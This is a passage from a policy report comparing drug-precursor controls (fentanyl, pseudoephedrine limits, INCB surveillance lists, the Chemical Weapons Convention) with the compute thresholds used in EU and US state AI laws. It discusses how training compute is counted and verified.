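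Other official figures are consistent with a shortage. Hille's *Fentanyl pipeline snapped* reports that the DEA seized about 29,000 kilograms of fentanyl in 2023 and 23,000 in 2024. The share of seized pills containing a potentially lethal dose fell from 76% in fiscal 2023 to 29% in fiscal 2025, according to Kiowa County Press' *Drop in opioid overdose deaths nears 50 percent since 2023*. The weaker pills are better evidence of a shortage than the drop in seized weight, which can also happen when police find a smaller share of the supply.

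The argument for a precursor shortage rests on Canada, where overdose deaths fell at about the same time as in the United States. Mexican groups make most of the fentanyl that Americans use, but Canadians make much of their own, so a problem confined to Mexico would not explain both declines. Both sets of producers buy precursors from China. In the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*, Caulkins said, "The commonality is back in China," and added that official action might or might not have been the cause. The DEA separately reported that many fentanyl makers in Mexico were having trouble getting some key precursors.

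The timing of the fall in deaths fits Chinese government action poorly. Deaths began to fall in June 2023, but the American and Chinese presidents didn't agree to resume cooperation on drugs until that November. PolitiFact reports that, according to Chinese official statements, China acted against precursor makers from late 2023. China's delayed listing of the precursors from the 2022 UN vote came later still, so it can't have started the decline. Quieter enforcement or a commercial disruption unrelated to drug policy might have started it, and later Chinese action could have deepened a shortage that had already begun.

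*Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) challenges the link between purity and deaths. It compares the national purity series with deaths in four regions of the United States from July 2022 to September 2024. While purity was rising, it did not track deaths in most regions and had only a modest association with them in the West. When both were falling, deaths were correlated with purity, but also with unrelated economic measures that followed the same path, such as consumer prices and consumer confidence. The paper's published data and code treat purity as rising until September 2023, three months after deaths began to fall.

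This is a serious objection to using purity as proof of a shortage, but it does not rule one out. The period of falling purity covers only 12 months, and the test uses one national figure for drug quality in every region, so it could easily miss a real effect. The DEA also told its laboratories in July 2023 to favour samples of 800 grams or more. Dasgupta and his colleagues suspect this made reported purity too high. If they are right, the true decline in purity may have begun earlier than the series suggests, which would fit the supply explanation better.

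Another study compared overdose deaths with fentanyl's share of the drugs that police seized. It linked less than 10% of the fall in deaths to the fall in that share, according to Filter's *Fentanyl's Prevalence in Drug Seizures Not Linked to Drop in OD Deaths*. But share is a poor measure of scarcity because it can stay the same while the total amount of drugs shrinks or fentanyl gets weaker.

The rival explanations also have difficulties. *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* (Midgette and Reuter, 2026) examines several of them, but Reuter also co-wrote the *Science* paper and so is not a neutral judge.

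Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, became available without prescription in the United States in 2023. If this had caused the decline in deaths, bystanders should have treated many more overdoses before ambulances arrived. The share of naloxone-related ambulance calls in which someone had already given the drug rose only from 16% to 20%, and much of that rise seems to reflect better record-keeping. The number of these calls fell by 25% to 30%, which suggests fewer overdoses. Canada had made naloxone available without prescription in 2016, but deaths there fell at about the same time as in the United States.

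The government also made it easier to prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. The monthly number of prescribers rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000, but the number of patients barely changed.

Deaths may also have fallen because so many of the people at greatest risk had already died. Fentanyl killed about 403,000 people between 2015 and 2023. But fentanyl reached New York City early, and drug deaths there still doubled between 2019 and 2022, when this effect should already have been slowing them.

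Changes in the drugs themselves look like a more plausible explanation. The share of fentanyl powder containing xylazine, an animal tranquilliser that can cause severe wounds, rose from about 20% to almost 40% in two years, and many users said in interviews that they had responded by taking less or no longer injecting. Pills may also have become more consistent, which makes an unexpectedly strong dose less likely. Either change could have happened without a shortage of precursors. Midgette and Reuter conclude that several causes almost certainly combined and that the decline remains largely a puzzle.

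The evidence makes a fentanyl shortage likely. Deaths that did not involve fentanyl stayed at about 21,000 to 22,000 a year, so the cause of the fall in fentanyl deaths was probably specific to the fentanyl market. The evidence that a loss of precursors caused the shortage is weaker, and the evidence that government controls caused that loss is weaker still. Liu similarly considers a supply shock plausible but does not treat it as settled that China reduced American deaths.

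The decline has also lasted longer than experience would predict. Driscoll (2026), in the University of Maryland's account of the research, notes that producers still have access to other chemicals and methods, and the Partnership to End Addiction says the researchers cannot explain why the effect has not worn off. If precursor controls did cause the decline, it would be their greatest success. But they don't usually work for this long, which is also a reason to look for other causes. In the Midwest, Northwestern University found that after 24 consecutive months of decline, death rates were falling more slowly and might be nearing a plateau.

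### How much time a control buys

Studies usually report the largest effect of a control, but its total benefit depends just as much on how long the effect lasts, as Reuter and Caulkins stress. Suppose a control halves hospital admissions and the effect then fades steadily to nothing over 18 months, roughly as in 1995. The average reduction over the period is 25%, so the control prevents as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months, half as many as if the 50% reduction had lasted throughout.

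The effect of the three American wholesale controls on hospital admissions had almost disappeared within 6 to 24 months. The European Union estimates that the 2024 group listing delayed criminals for nearly two years, which is near the top of that range. The effect of Mexico's controls may have lasted longer, since methamphetamine purity did not recover until about 2011, but by then producers had permanently switched to a different starting material.

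Governments can extend the benefit only by controlling the replacement chemical before it ends, and they have rarely acted that fast. The American wholesale controls took effect in November 1989, August 1995 and October 1997, at intervals of 69 and 26 months. A shortage like the one in 1995 would be mostly over before the UN could complete its procedure for controlling a replacement chemical.

The burden on legal sellers and buyers does not fade in the same way. Pharmacies must still keep records and customers must still show identification for cold medicine, whether or not anyone nearby makes methamphetamine from it. Reuter and Caulkins warned that if producers adapt while the regulatory burden stays the same, a control that was worthwhile at first can become more burdensome than it is worth.

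## Enforcement gaps, and rules that reach beyond the list

Drug producers can sometimes still obtain a listed chemical instead of switching to a substitute, because the law limits each buyer separately, exempts medicines that contain the chemical, or goes unenforced in some countries. Governments have tried to close these gaps, and some have written rules that also cover unlisted chemicals. Most of these broader rules depend on what a chemical is for or what its seller knew, which is harder to establish than the chemical's name and weight.

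### Purchase limits on cold medicine

The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which became law in 2006, set national limits on retail sales of pseudoephedrine in the United States. A shop may sell a customer no more than 3.6 grams a day, and a customer may buy no more than 9 grams in 30 days. Shops must keep the products behind the counter and record sales in a logbook.

Police found far fewer home laboratories after the restrictions began, but only for a few years. *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, tracks laboratory "incidents", meaning seizures of laboratories, dump sites, chemicals or glassware. Safety News Alert's *Would prescription-only pseudoephedrine cut down on meth use?* gives the yearly figures: 24,155 incidents in 2004, 6,951 in 2007 and 15,314 in 2010. Incidents fell by 71% in three years, and the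 rise over the next three reversed about half of that drop. States had begun restricting sales in 2004, so the federal law cannot explain the whole fall. The 2011 figure, 13,530, is probably an undercount, because police had to report an incident only if the DEA paid for the clean-up, and the DEA had no clean-up money for much of that year.

Officials gave GAO two main reasons for the rise after 2007. Producers were getting around the limits by spreading purchases across many buyers and shops. A new technique had also made very small batches practical, and these need less medicine, so purchase limits hinder them less. The incident count can't show how much each change contributed.

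It also exaggerates the recovery in production, because a tiny laboratory counts as much as a large one. Of the laboratories seized between 2008 and 2011 whose capacity police recorded, more than 87% made less than two ounces at a time. Mexican organisations supplied about 80% of the methamphetamine that Americans used. Small laboratories still did a lot of local damage. Between 2007 and 2011, Tennessee removed 1,625 children from homes with laboratories and placed them in foster care, at a cost of about $70 million.

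Some states replaced separate logbooks with a shared electronic system to enforce the limits better. The medicines' manufacturers paid for the system, which adds up a customer's purchases at different shops and blocks a sale that would exceed the limit. GAO examined the three states that had tracked sales electronically for longest, Kentucky, Oklahoma and Tennessee, and concluded that tracking helped police enforce the limits and investigate suspects but did not reduce laboratory incidents. The system worked as designed, but the limit applied to each customer and the purchases were spread across many. Mattson (2014) notes in *2014 Follow-up Report*, a briefing for Tennessee's legislature, that Tennessee and Missouri had the most incidents in the country between 2008 and 2012.

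Oregon and Mississippi instead required a prescription. They didn't limit the quantity prescribed, so in effect they replaced a quantity threshold with a health professional's judgement. Incidents fell in both states, and GAO concluded that the requirement appeared to have contributed. The evidence for the cause is weaker than the evidence for the fall, because GAO had enough data for a statistical analysis only in Oregon, and incidents had stayed low across the western states since the earlier sales restrictions. The studies of Mississippi's drug market found that fewer small laboratories did not mean less methamphetamine.

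The prescription rule also affected people with colds. Sales of the medicines fell, but GAO could not say whether consumers were worse off overall, partly because nobody had good data on the cost of getting a prescription. Doctors and pharmacists did not report a large increase in work. From 2010 on, legislators in 18 states introduced at least 69 bills for similar rules, but when GAO reported, only Oregon and Mississippi had a statewide requirement. Mattson reports that 18 local governments in Tennessee passed their own prescription rules in 2013, and that the state's attorney general issued an opinion against them that December.

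New Zealand has since loosened its sales rules. In April 2024, according to INCB, it let pharmacists sell cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine without a prescription, provided they first consult the customer and record a name and address. It kept its border restrictions on the ingredient.

### Exemptions for finished medicines

Limits on cold medicine exist because controls on the raw ingredient leave a gap. The UN drug treaty exempts some medicines, and governments have to decide which ones qualify. A generous exemption spares pharmacies and patients a lot of paperwork, but the same ingredient then gets less scrutiny in medicines than in bulk.

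INCB wants governments to control medicines that contain listed chemicals in the same way as the chemicals themselves. Its figures suggest that the problem is growing. For 2023, governments reported seizing more than 15 tonnes of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in all forms, more than in the previous two years combined. Seizures of medicines containing pseudoephedrine also continued to rise, though seizures are only weak evidence of how much the trade has grown.

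Traffickers can obtain medicines from pharmacies even in a country that controls imports well. Egypt's drug regulator issued instructions to pharmacies in April 2023 because traffickers kept trying to get pseudoephedrine products from them, and a pharmacy that breaks the rules can be shut temporarily. Labels can also mislead, and when Czech authorities seized medicines that purportedly came from the United Arab Emirates, the two governments had to exchange information about them through INCB. The Board also advises governments to monitor domestic manufacturers to prevent the production of fake medicines. In October 2024 it began a three-month operation in which 60 countries and territories checked trade in the two ingredients, including in finished medicines.

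### Uneven adoption

By November 2024, all but six countries, four in Oceania and two in Africa, had joined the UN drug treaty. But joining does not guarantee that a country enforces the controls. Thirteen countries had not given INCB information about an authority responsible for precursors, and others had three or more authorities with unclear or overlapping roles. Twenty-six parties had not filed the required annual report for at least ten years, and another 14 had not filed one for five years.

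Participation in advance notices of shipments looks better. Mishra reports that more than 190 countries and territories cooperated through INCB's online platform in 2025, and that it handled over 34,000 planned shipments of listed precursors. But this is the broadest measure. INCB counted registered users in 170 countries and territories in July 2025. In late 2024, officials in 145 used the platform almost daily, and even fewer governments had made the formal request that obliges exporters to notify them.

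Governments have sent about 500,000 notices since the platform opened in 2006, and the recipients have viewed 85% of them, which leaves roughly 75,000 unread. INCB is particularly concerned about importing authorities in Africa, some of which do not check their notices regularly or at all.

Well-equipped governments can also fail to prevent diversion. France used the platform to announce a shipment to Libya of 500 kilograms each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. INCB identified the shipment as suspicious, met the countries involved, and came to believe that the goods had been diverted inside the European Union. The notice system gave investigators a record to work from, but it did not prevent the diversion.

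INCB also publishes a rough quantity limit for each country. Governments estimate how much of certain stimulant precursors their lawful users need each year, and an exporting country can compare a planned shipment with the estimate. The Board asks questions when shipments approach or exceed that amount. By November 2024, 185 governments had supplied at least one estimate. Some estimates were more than ten years old, and several countries had claimed to need far more than they imported. An inflated estimate makes the check nearly useless, because a large suspicious order can still fall below the limit.

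National rules differ even more for chemicals outside the treaty's tables. INCB knows of about 50 countries that control at least one of these chemicals, while 66 governments have reported seizing them. Some rules also depend on the destination. In November 2025, China added the US, Mexico and Canada to the destinations for which exporters of certain precursors need a special licence, according to Xinhua's *China tightens precursor chemical exports to US, Mexico, Canada* (2025). A rule like this can respond quickly to a problem in one market, but it relies on other importing countries to control the same chemicals after they arrive.

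### Surveillance lists

A surveillance list names chemicals that drug makers are known to use but that governments do not fully control. It is meant to make officials or suppliers more careful without requiring a licence for every sale.

INCB has kept an international surveillance list since the UN's Economic and Social Council asked for one in 1996. The list creates no binding duties under the treaty, but INCB can add a chemical without a vote by governments if there is substantial information that drug makers use it. The list includes individual substitutes and broader definitions that cover the common relatives of listed precursors. It also marks chemicals with no recognised lawful use and recommends steps that authorities and companies can take. Recent additions include precursors of nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids, and substances that dealers mix into drugs.

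INCB's incident data give some idea of how much the surveillance list adds. The treaty's tables covered 12% of the 147 chemicals that officials reported in the year to November 2024. The surveillance list covered another 38 chemicals, which raised the combined share to 38%. About half of the chemicals (76) were on neither list, even though the surveillance list needs no vote. Most of the rest were cutting agents and similar materials.

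Only governments can see the international list, according to INCB's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted*. Secrecy presumably makes the list less useful to traffickers, but it also leaves chemical companies dependent on their own governments to pass on the warning.

Governments can share notices about unlisted chemicals through a voluntary version of INCB's shipment platform, which opened in October 2022. By July 2025, it had active users in 80 countries and territories, who had sent a total of 2,400 notices, compared with more than 30,000 a year on the main platform. A few exporters account for most of the notices. As of November 2024, only 15 governments had sent any, to 66 importing countries and territories.

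The United States publishes its surveillance list and backs it with a penalty. A 1996 law requires the list, and the latest update is DEA's *Special Surveillance List of Chemicals, Products, Materials and Equipment* (2025). The DEA added 16 chemical entries, widened an existing one to cover a family of related chemicals, and added five ingredients used to bind or fill tablets. The list also includes equipment such as tablet presses. The DEA signed the update on 27 May 2025, and it took effect eight days later, on 4 June. The UN listings of 2024 took more than eight months to go from vote to control.

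A supplier can sell anything on the American list without keeping new records or sending reports. But it faces a civil penalty if a customer uses the item, or tries to use it, to make an illegal drug or a listed chemical and the supplier sold it with "reckless disregard" for that use. The law set the maximum at $250,000, which inflation adjustments had raised to $470,640 by 2023. Recklessness generally means ignoring a serious risk, so the government has to show more than carelessness.

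The law makes recklessness easier to prove by letting the Attorney General warn a firm in writing that one of its customers has used laboratory supplies for illegal production. If the firm sells that customer a listed item two weeks or more after the warning, a court will presume it acted recklessly unless the firm shows otherwise. A supplier that has received no letter is in a much stronger position, so the rule works best against customers whom investigators have already identified.

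The American list also partly closes the gap for finished medicines, because it covers every product containing a listed chemical, including medicines and supplements exempt from the ordinary controls. A shop that sells these products normally has no new duties, but it can't rely on the exemption if it recklessly supplies an illegal drug maker.

Article 13 of the UN treaty similarly asks governments to take the measures they consider appropriate to prevent trade in materials and equipment for illegal drug production. Unlike the precursor controls in Article 12, this obligation does not depend on tables of listed substances. It is also vague, and governments have only recently begun to report much about equipment. Equipment incidents on INCB's information-sharing system rose from 14 to 130 in a year, but 109 of the 130 were tablet machine interceptions reported by US border officials.

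### The purpose-based ban on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than any surveillance list. It treats every toxic chemical, and every precursor of one, as a chemical weapon whether or not it is on a list, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose such as industry, farming, medicine, research or protection against chemical weapons. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals.

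Intentions are hard to observe, so the definition adds a test that inspectors can apply, which is whether the types and quantities of a chemical are consistent with its permitted purpose. A water company can hold many tonnes of chlorine, but the same stock would be hard to explain at a military base with nothing to disinfect. Quantity is therefore evidence of purpose, and no single threshold separates a lawful stock from a weapon.

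The treaty's three lists, called schedules, serve a different function. They determine which chemicals governments must declare, which plants international inspectors visit routinely, and which trade is restricted. Schedule 1, the strictest, covers chemicals with few or no peaceful uses. Chlorine is not on any schedule, but investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used it as a weapon in the town of Saraqib in 2018.

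The first change to the schedules shows why this separation matters. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent that no schedule listed. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed additions to Schedule 1, and Russia made a separate proposal. The treaty's members adopted both by consensus in November 2019. The additions, some of which cover whole families of chemicals, took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

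Using the nerve agent as a weapon was illegal throughout those 27 months, because the ban depends on a chemical's purpose. From 2020, members also had to declare the newly listed chemicals, limit their production and open facilities to inspection. Under the drug treaty, a similar delay would have left trade in the chemical outside international control until the listing took effect. The ban on chemical weapons applies automatically, whereas the European Commission must decide to use its power to designate individual AI models.

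Inspectors enforcing a ban that has no list must still be able to recognise what they find. The database that OPCW teams use on site includes unlisted chemicals relevant to the treaty, according to the categories in an OPCW note (2026). But routine inspections depend mainly on what governments declare, and many declarations arrive late. Of the members with activities to declare for 2024, 69 did so by the deadline of 31 March 2025 and 14 more did so afterwards (OPCW, 2025). A year later, 66 met the deadline, according to another OPCW note (2026). One member had still not submitted the initial declaration due when a country joins.

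If a member of the treaty suspects undeclared activity, it can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. No member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The ban covers every toxic chemical in principle, but the routine checks on unlisted ones are much weaker.

### What broad rules cost

A list is easy to follow because a company can look up its product and see whether it needs a licence. Under a rule based on purpose or knowledge, the company has to judge its customers, and it may not learn that it judged badly until a prosecutor challenges its decision. This is difficult with the tablet ingredients on the American surveillance list, since most people who buy them are making ordinary pills. The DEA says that the update to the list imposes no new regulatory burden because it requires no records or reports. That is true of the formal duties, but a cautious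 supplier will keep records anyway to show that it asked the right questions.

The controls also delay lawful trade. In the year to November 2024, importing governments objected to 8% of the notices on INCB's main platform, up from 5% the year before. Most objections were administrative, and most of the affected shipments went ahead once officials found no evidence of illegal activity. On the voluntary platform, governments had objected to about 13% of notices since it opened, mostly for common chemicals with many lawful uses. Some of those objections may have kept chemicals from drug makers, but they also show how often broader controls disrupt ordinary business.

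Governments can instead extend the list, though this requires more licences. Under the Home Office's *Circular 003/2026* (2026), existing requirements for licences and consignment documents will apply to a wider set of precursors in Britain. A longer list is more predictable than a rule about knowledge, but every company handling the added chemicals has to comply, including those that no trafficker has ever approached.

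Proof is the hardest part of enforcing a broad rule. The UN drug treaty requires governments to criminalize supplying equipment, materials or listed chemicals "knowing" that they are for illegal drug production. A broker several sales away from a laboratory can plausibly deny knowing. The American system of written warnings deals with this for customers already under suspicion, and the quantity test in the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors infer a purpose from a stock that makes no commercial sense. Neither helps much with a first sale of an ordinary amount to an unknown buyer. INCB has started working with an international association of judges to explain how drug makers' chemicals are changing, since courts may have to decide what a supplier knew about a chemical the judge has never heard of.

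Penalties based on knowledge also tend to come too late. An export licence or advance notice gives officials a chance to stop a shipment. A penalty for reckless supply normally comes after the sale, so it protects the public only if suppliers expect to be caught and therefore refuse suspicious orders.

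## The compute thresholds in AI law and what they count

To enforce chemical rules that cover more than a list of substances, authorities have to establish what a seller knew or what a stock of chemicals is for. AI laws mostly avoid such questions by starting from the number of operations used to train a model. The laws set thresholds that differ by a factor of ten, and they also disagree on which operations count toward the total.

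The higher number, 10^26 operations, comes from the 2023 US executive order, which required developers to report to the federal government on models above it. The order ended in January 2025, but some state laws still use the number. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the order's, and California and New York use it too.

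### The numbers and the duties

California was the first state to act. After its governor vetoed a stricter bill, legislators narrowed the replacement, SB 53, before passing it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators excluded models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a plan for independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) reports that the governor signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

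New York passed its RAISE Act the same year, then amended it to resemble California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Illinois enacted its own law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template.

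| Law and threshold | Effect of crossing | Revenue test | Main duties | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, above 10^23 FLOP | Probably a general-purpose model, if it generates language, or images or video from text | None | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | 2 August 2025 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
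| EU AI Act, above 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | None | The duties above, plus notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | 2 August 2025 | As above |
| California SB 53, above 10^26 operations | "Frontier developer" | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | All: report with each release, safety incidents within 15 days. Large: safety framework, risk summaries | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
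| New York RAISE Act, above 10^26 operations | "Frontier developer" | As in California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours. Large: also a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315, above 10^26 operations | "Frontier developer" | As in California | As in New York. Large: framework and yearly independent audit from 2028 | 1 January 2027 | As in New York |

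The Commission could not fine developers under the EU rules until August 2026. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU's lower figure is only an indicator that a model is general-purpose. The AI Act defines such a model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and the Commission wanted a criterion that companies could check more easily. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the figure at roughly the compute used to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. An earlier draft had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smallest models in its sample, which universities and non-profits had built purely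 for research, did not represent the models the law was meant to cover.

A model above the indicator can still fall outside the law. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the indicator, that generates text but is excluded because it only transcribes speech. A model below 10^23 FLOP can also count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

The higher EU threshold has more legal force. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins and to notify it then if the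 estimate exceeds the threshold.

The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. Promising safeguards does not help, because the Commission reasons that a model that needs them still poses the risk. A developer has a better chance if it shows that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission will consider benchmark scores and how far the model's total compute exceeds 10^25, and it says the standard will rise as models improve. The presumption is therefore easier to rebut for a model just over the threshold than for one at 10^26, and it becomes easier to rebut as the leading models advance.

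The state laws don't offer this kind of exception. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, however capable the model is. But the duties are light for a company with modest revenue. It must publish a short report with each release, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Only a developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue tests. The civil penalties in all three states are also limited to these developers, so a smaller developer that ignores its reporting duties doesn't face them.

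Revenue is a proxy too, for a company's ability to bear the cost of compliance. A revenue test exempts small firms, but it would also exempt a company that had raised billions from investors and sold little so far, however powerful its model. According to the California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and the state may then need more legislation. The EU has no revenue test, so a start-up with a 10^25 FLOP model has the same basic duties as Google.

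New York and Illinois come closest to requiring permission. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. This provision gives the regulator no power to refuse a complete filing because the model looks dangerous, so it works as a register, not a licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, though other penalties can be added.

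The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar filing rule and adds the audits that California dropped. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

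### What goes into the total

For the 10^23 indicator, the Commission counts only the compute that directly changes the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it uses a cumulative total that generally covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pretraining (the long first run on a large body of data), later fine-tuning on narrower material, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training reinforces the successful attempts.

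The total also keeps growing after release. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its model after pretraining starts as part of the life of one model, and the state laws also add later training to the original run. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 2.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26, which is above the state threshold even though neither stage reaches it alone.

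The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, including samples the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. Suppose a developer has a model with 500 billion active parameters write 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best trillion. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the total is 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 10^25 FLOP. Any training on that text would put the new model over the EU threshold. If only the kept tokens counted, the text would add 10^24 FLOP.

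The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a model whose outputs a developer trains on, whether that model writes training text or is the parent model in distillation. They do include the compute used to train any existing parameters that the developer builds into its own model.

Developers can also leave out safety testing, the training of separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and research that helps only by teaching staff something. These exclusions are sensible, since otherwise a developer that tested its model more thoroughly would be more likely to cross the threshold. But the rule on discarded data looks hard to apply. Discarded samples count if the developer needed them to select the good ones, but a failed experiment in generating data does not count if the developer discards its results. A company that generates several batches of text and uses only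 some of them will have to decide whether the unused batches were part of the selection or a failed experiment.

*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected to counting synthetic data at all. It argued that a synthetic dataset rarely ends up whole in the final training material, and that isolating the compute used to generate the part that does is technically infeasible. The Commission's rule partly resolves this, because a developer that must count the discarded samples doesn't need to separate them from the rest. The problem remains for a company that produces one large stock of text and draws on it for several models.

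The state laws are much less detailed. They list the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not synthetic data or distillation. The same project could therefore total 1.1 × 10^26 by the Commission's method and 9 × 10^25 on a narrow reading of the state definition. New York's regulator can write rules to implement the state's act, which might settle whether compute for synthetic data and distillation counts there.

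The American definition is broader in one respect. It counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't lower its total by switching to integer arithmetic. The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision, so the less precise calculations that save time and money on newer chips don't reduce the total either.

### Changes to another developer's model

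Many companies train someone else's model further, and the European Commission did not want all of them to take on a developer's duties. According to its *General FAQ*, a company becomes the provider of the changed model, and so legally responsible for it, only if the changes use more than one-third of the compute used to train the original.

Take a model with 300 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens:

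original training = 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

one-third of that = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Another company trains all of the model's parameters on a further 4.9 trillion tokens:

added training = 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (4.9 × 10^12) ≈ 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The added compute is 32.7% of the original, just under the one-third limit. The company does not become a provider by this test, although it has used almost enough compute to make a new model subject to the systemic-risk rules. If the original developer had done the same work, it would have had to add all the compute to its total and keep its risk assessment up to date.

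The result changes if the company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the limit for a systemic-risk model is then one-third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company in the example has used more than two and a half times that amount, so it would become a provider. Companies may therefore face a stricter limit because the developer of the model they build on keeps its compute figures secret.

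Once a company passes the limit, its duties depend on the original model. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says the company normally has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the added data and compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

The Commission deliberately set the one-third limit high, and it expects most fine-tuning to stay well below it. But Hooker's evidence on techniques applied after the main training run suggests that some important changes will also stay below the limit. The rule is better at sparing small companies than at identifying risky modifications.

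The state laws have no fraction. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. This wording seems to exclude a company that makes small changes to another developer's frontier model, because the company did not use that much compute itself. This exclusion is less certain in Illinois, where the definition omits the phrase about what the person has used.

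### Who does the counting

Under all of these laws, developers calculate their own totals. In the EU they can use any method, provided that they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%, and they must record their assumptions. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25 and still have estimated properly. The company in the one-third example is also well within the margin of error. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

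A developer whose model crosses 10^25 floating-point operations has to send the Commission its estimate, to two significant figures, with a description of the method. Below the threshold, a developer has to keep monitoring its total but doesn't have to notify the Commission. The Commission therefore receives calculations only from companies that report they are covered, although it has most reason to check those just under the threshold. It can fine a company that should have notified it and did not, but it first has to suspect that the company crossed the threshold.

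The states require even less. The report that California requires with each release covers the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar matters, but not training compute. New York and Illinois require the same items. Their regulators can ask for more in the disclosure statement, and both will publish a list of the large developers that have filed one. If a company is missing from the list, the public won't know whether it is below the threshold, has too little revenue or has failed to file.

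Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its size and training data or from the hardware used, but companies rarely publish these figures for their largest models. The Carnegie Endowment had to rely on outside analysts' estimates to describe which models SB 53 covered. Customs officers can weigh a drum of chemicals themselves, but outsiders need access to the records of the company or its cloud provider to measure a training run.

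*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to manage and disclose their risks while giving government the power to verify what they say. There is still little verification of compute. Illinois's auditors will see a company's internal records only if it already counts as a large frontier developer, so they won't visit one that has wrongly concluded it is below the threshold.

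Employees are another possible check. California and Illinois protect employees who report violations, but their special protections cover only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training computers and knows how much compute was actually used may not qualify, and would then have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws.

California's legislature seems to have recognised the problem. When the state's Department of Technology makes its yearly recommendations on the law's definitions, it must consider whether someone other than the developer could verify who is covered. It must also consider whether a developer can tell before training starts whether it will be covered, which favours a threshold based on compute over one based on test results.

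### The federal bills

Congress has not replaced the revoked executive order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

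Their strongest powers depend on events or official judgements. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its main restriction would take effect when the government decided that a particular model was dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harmed third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

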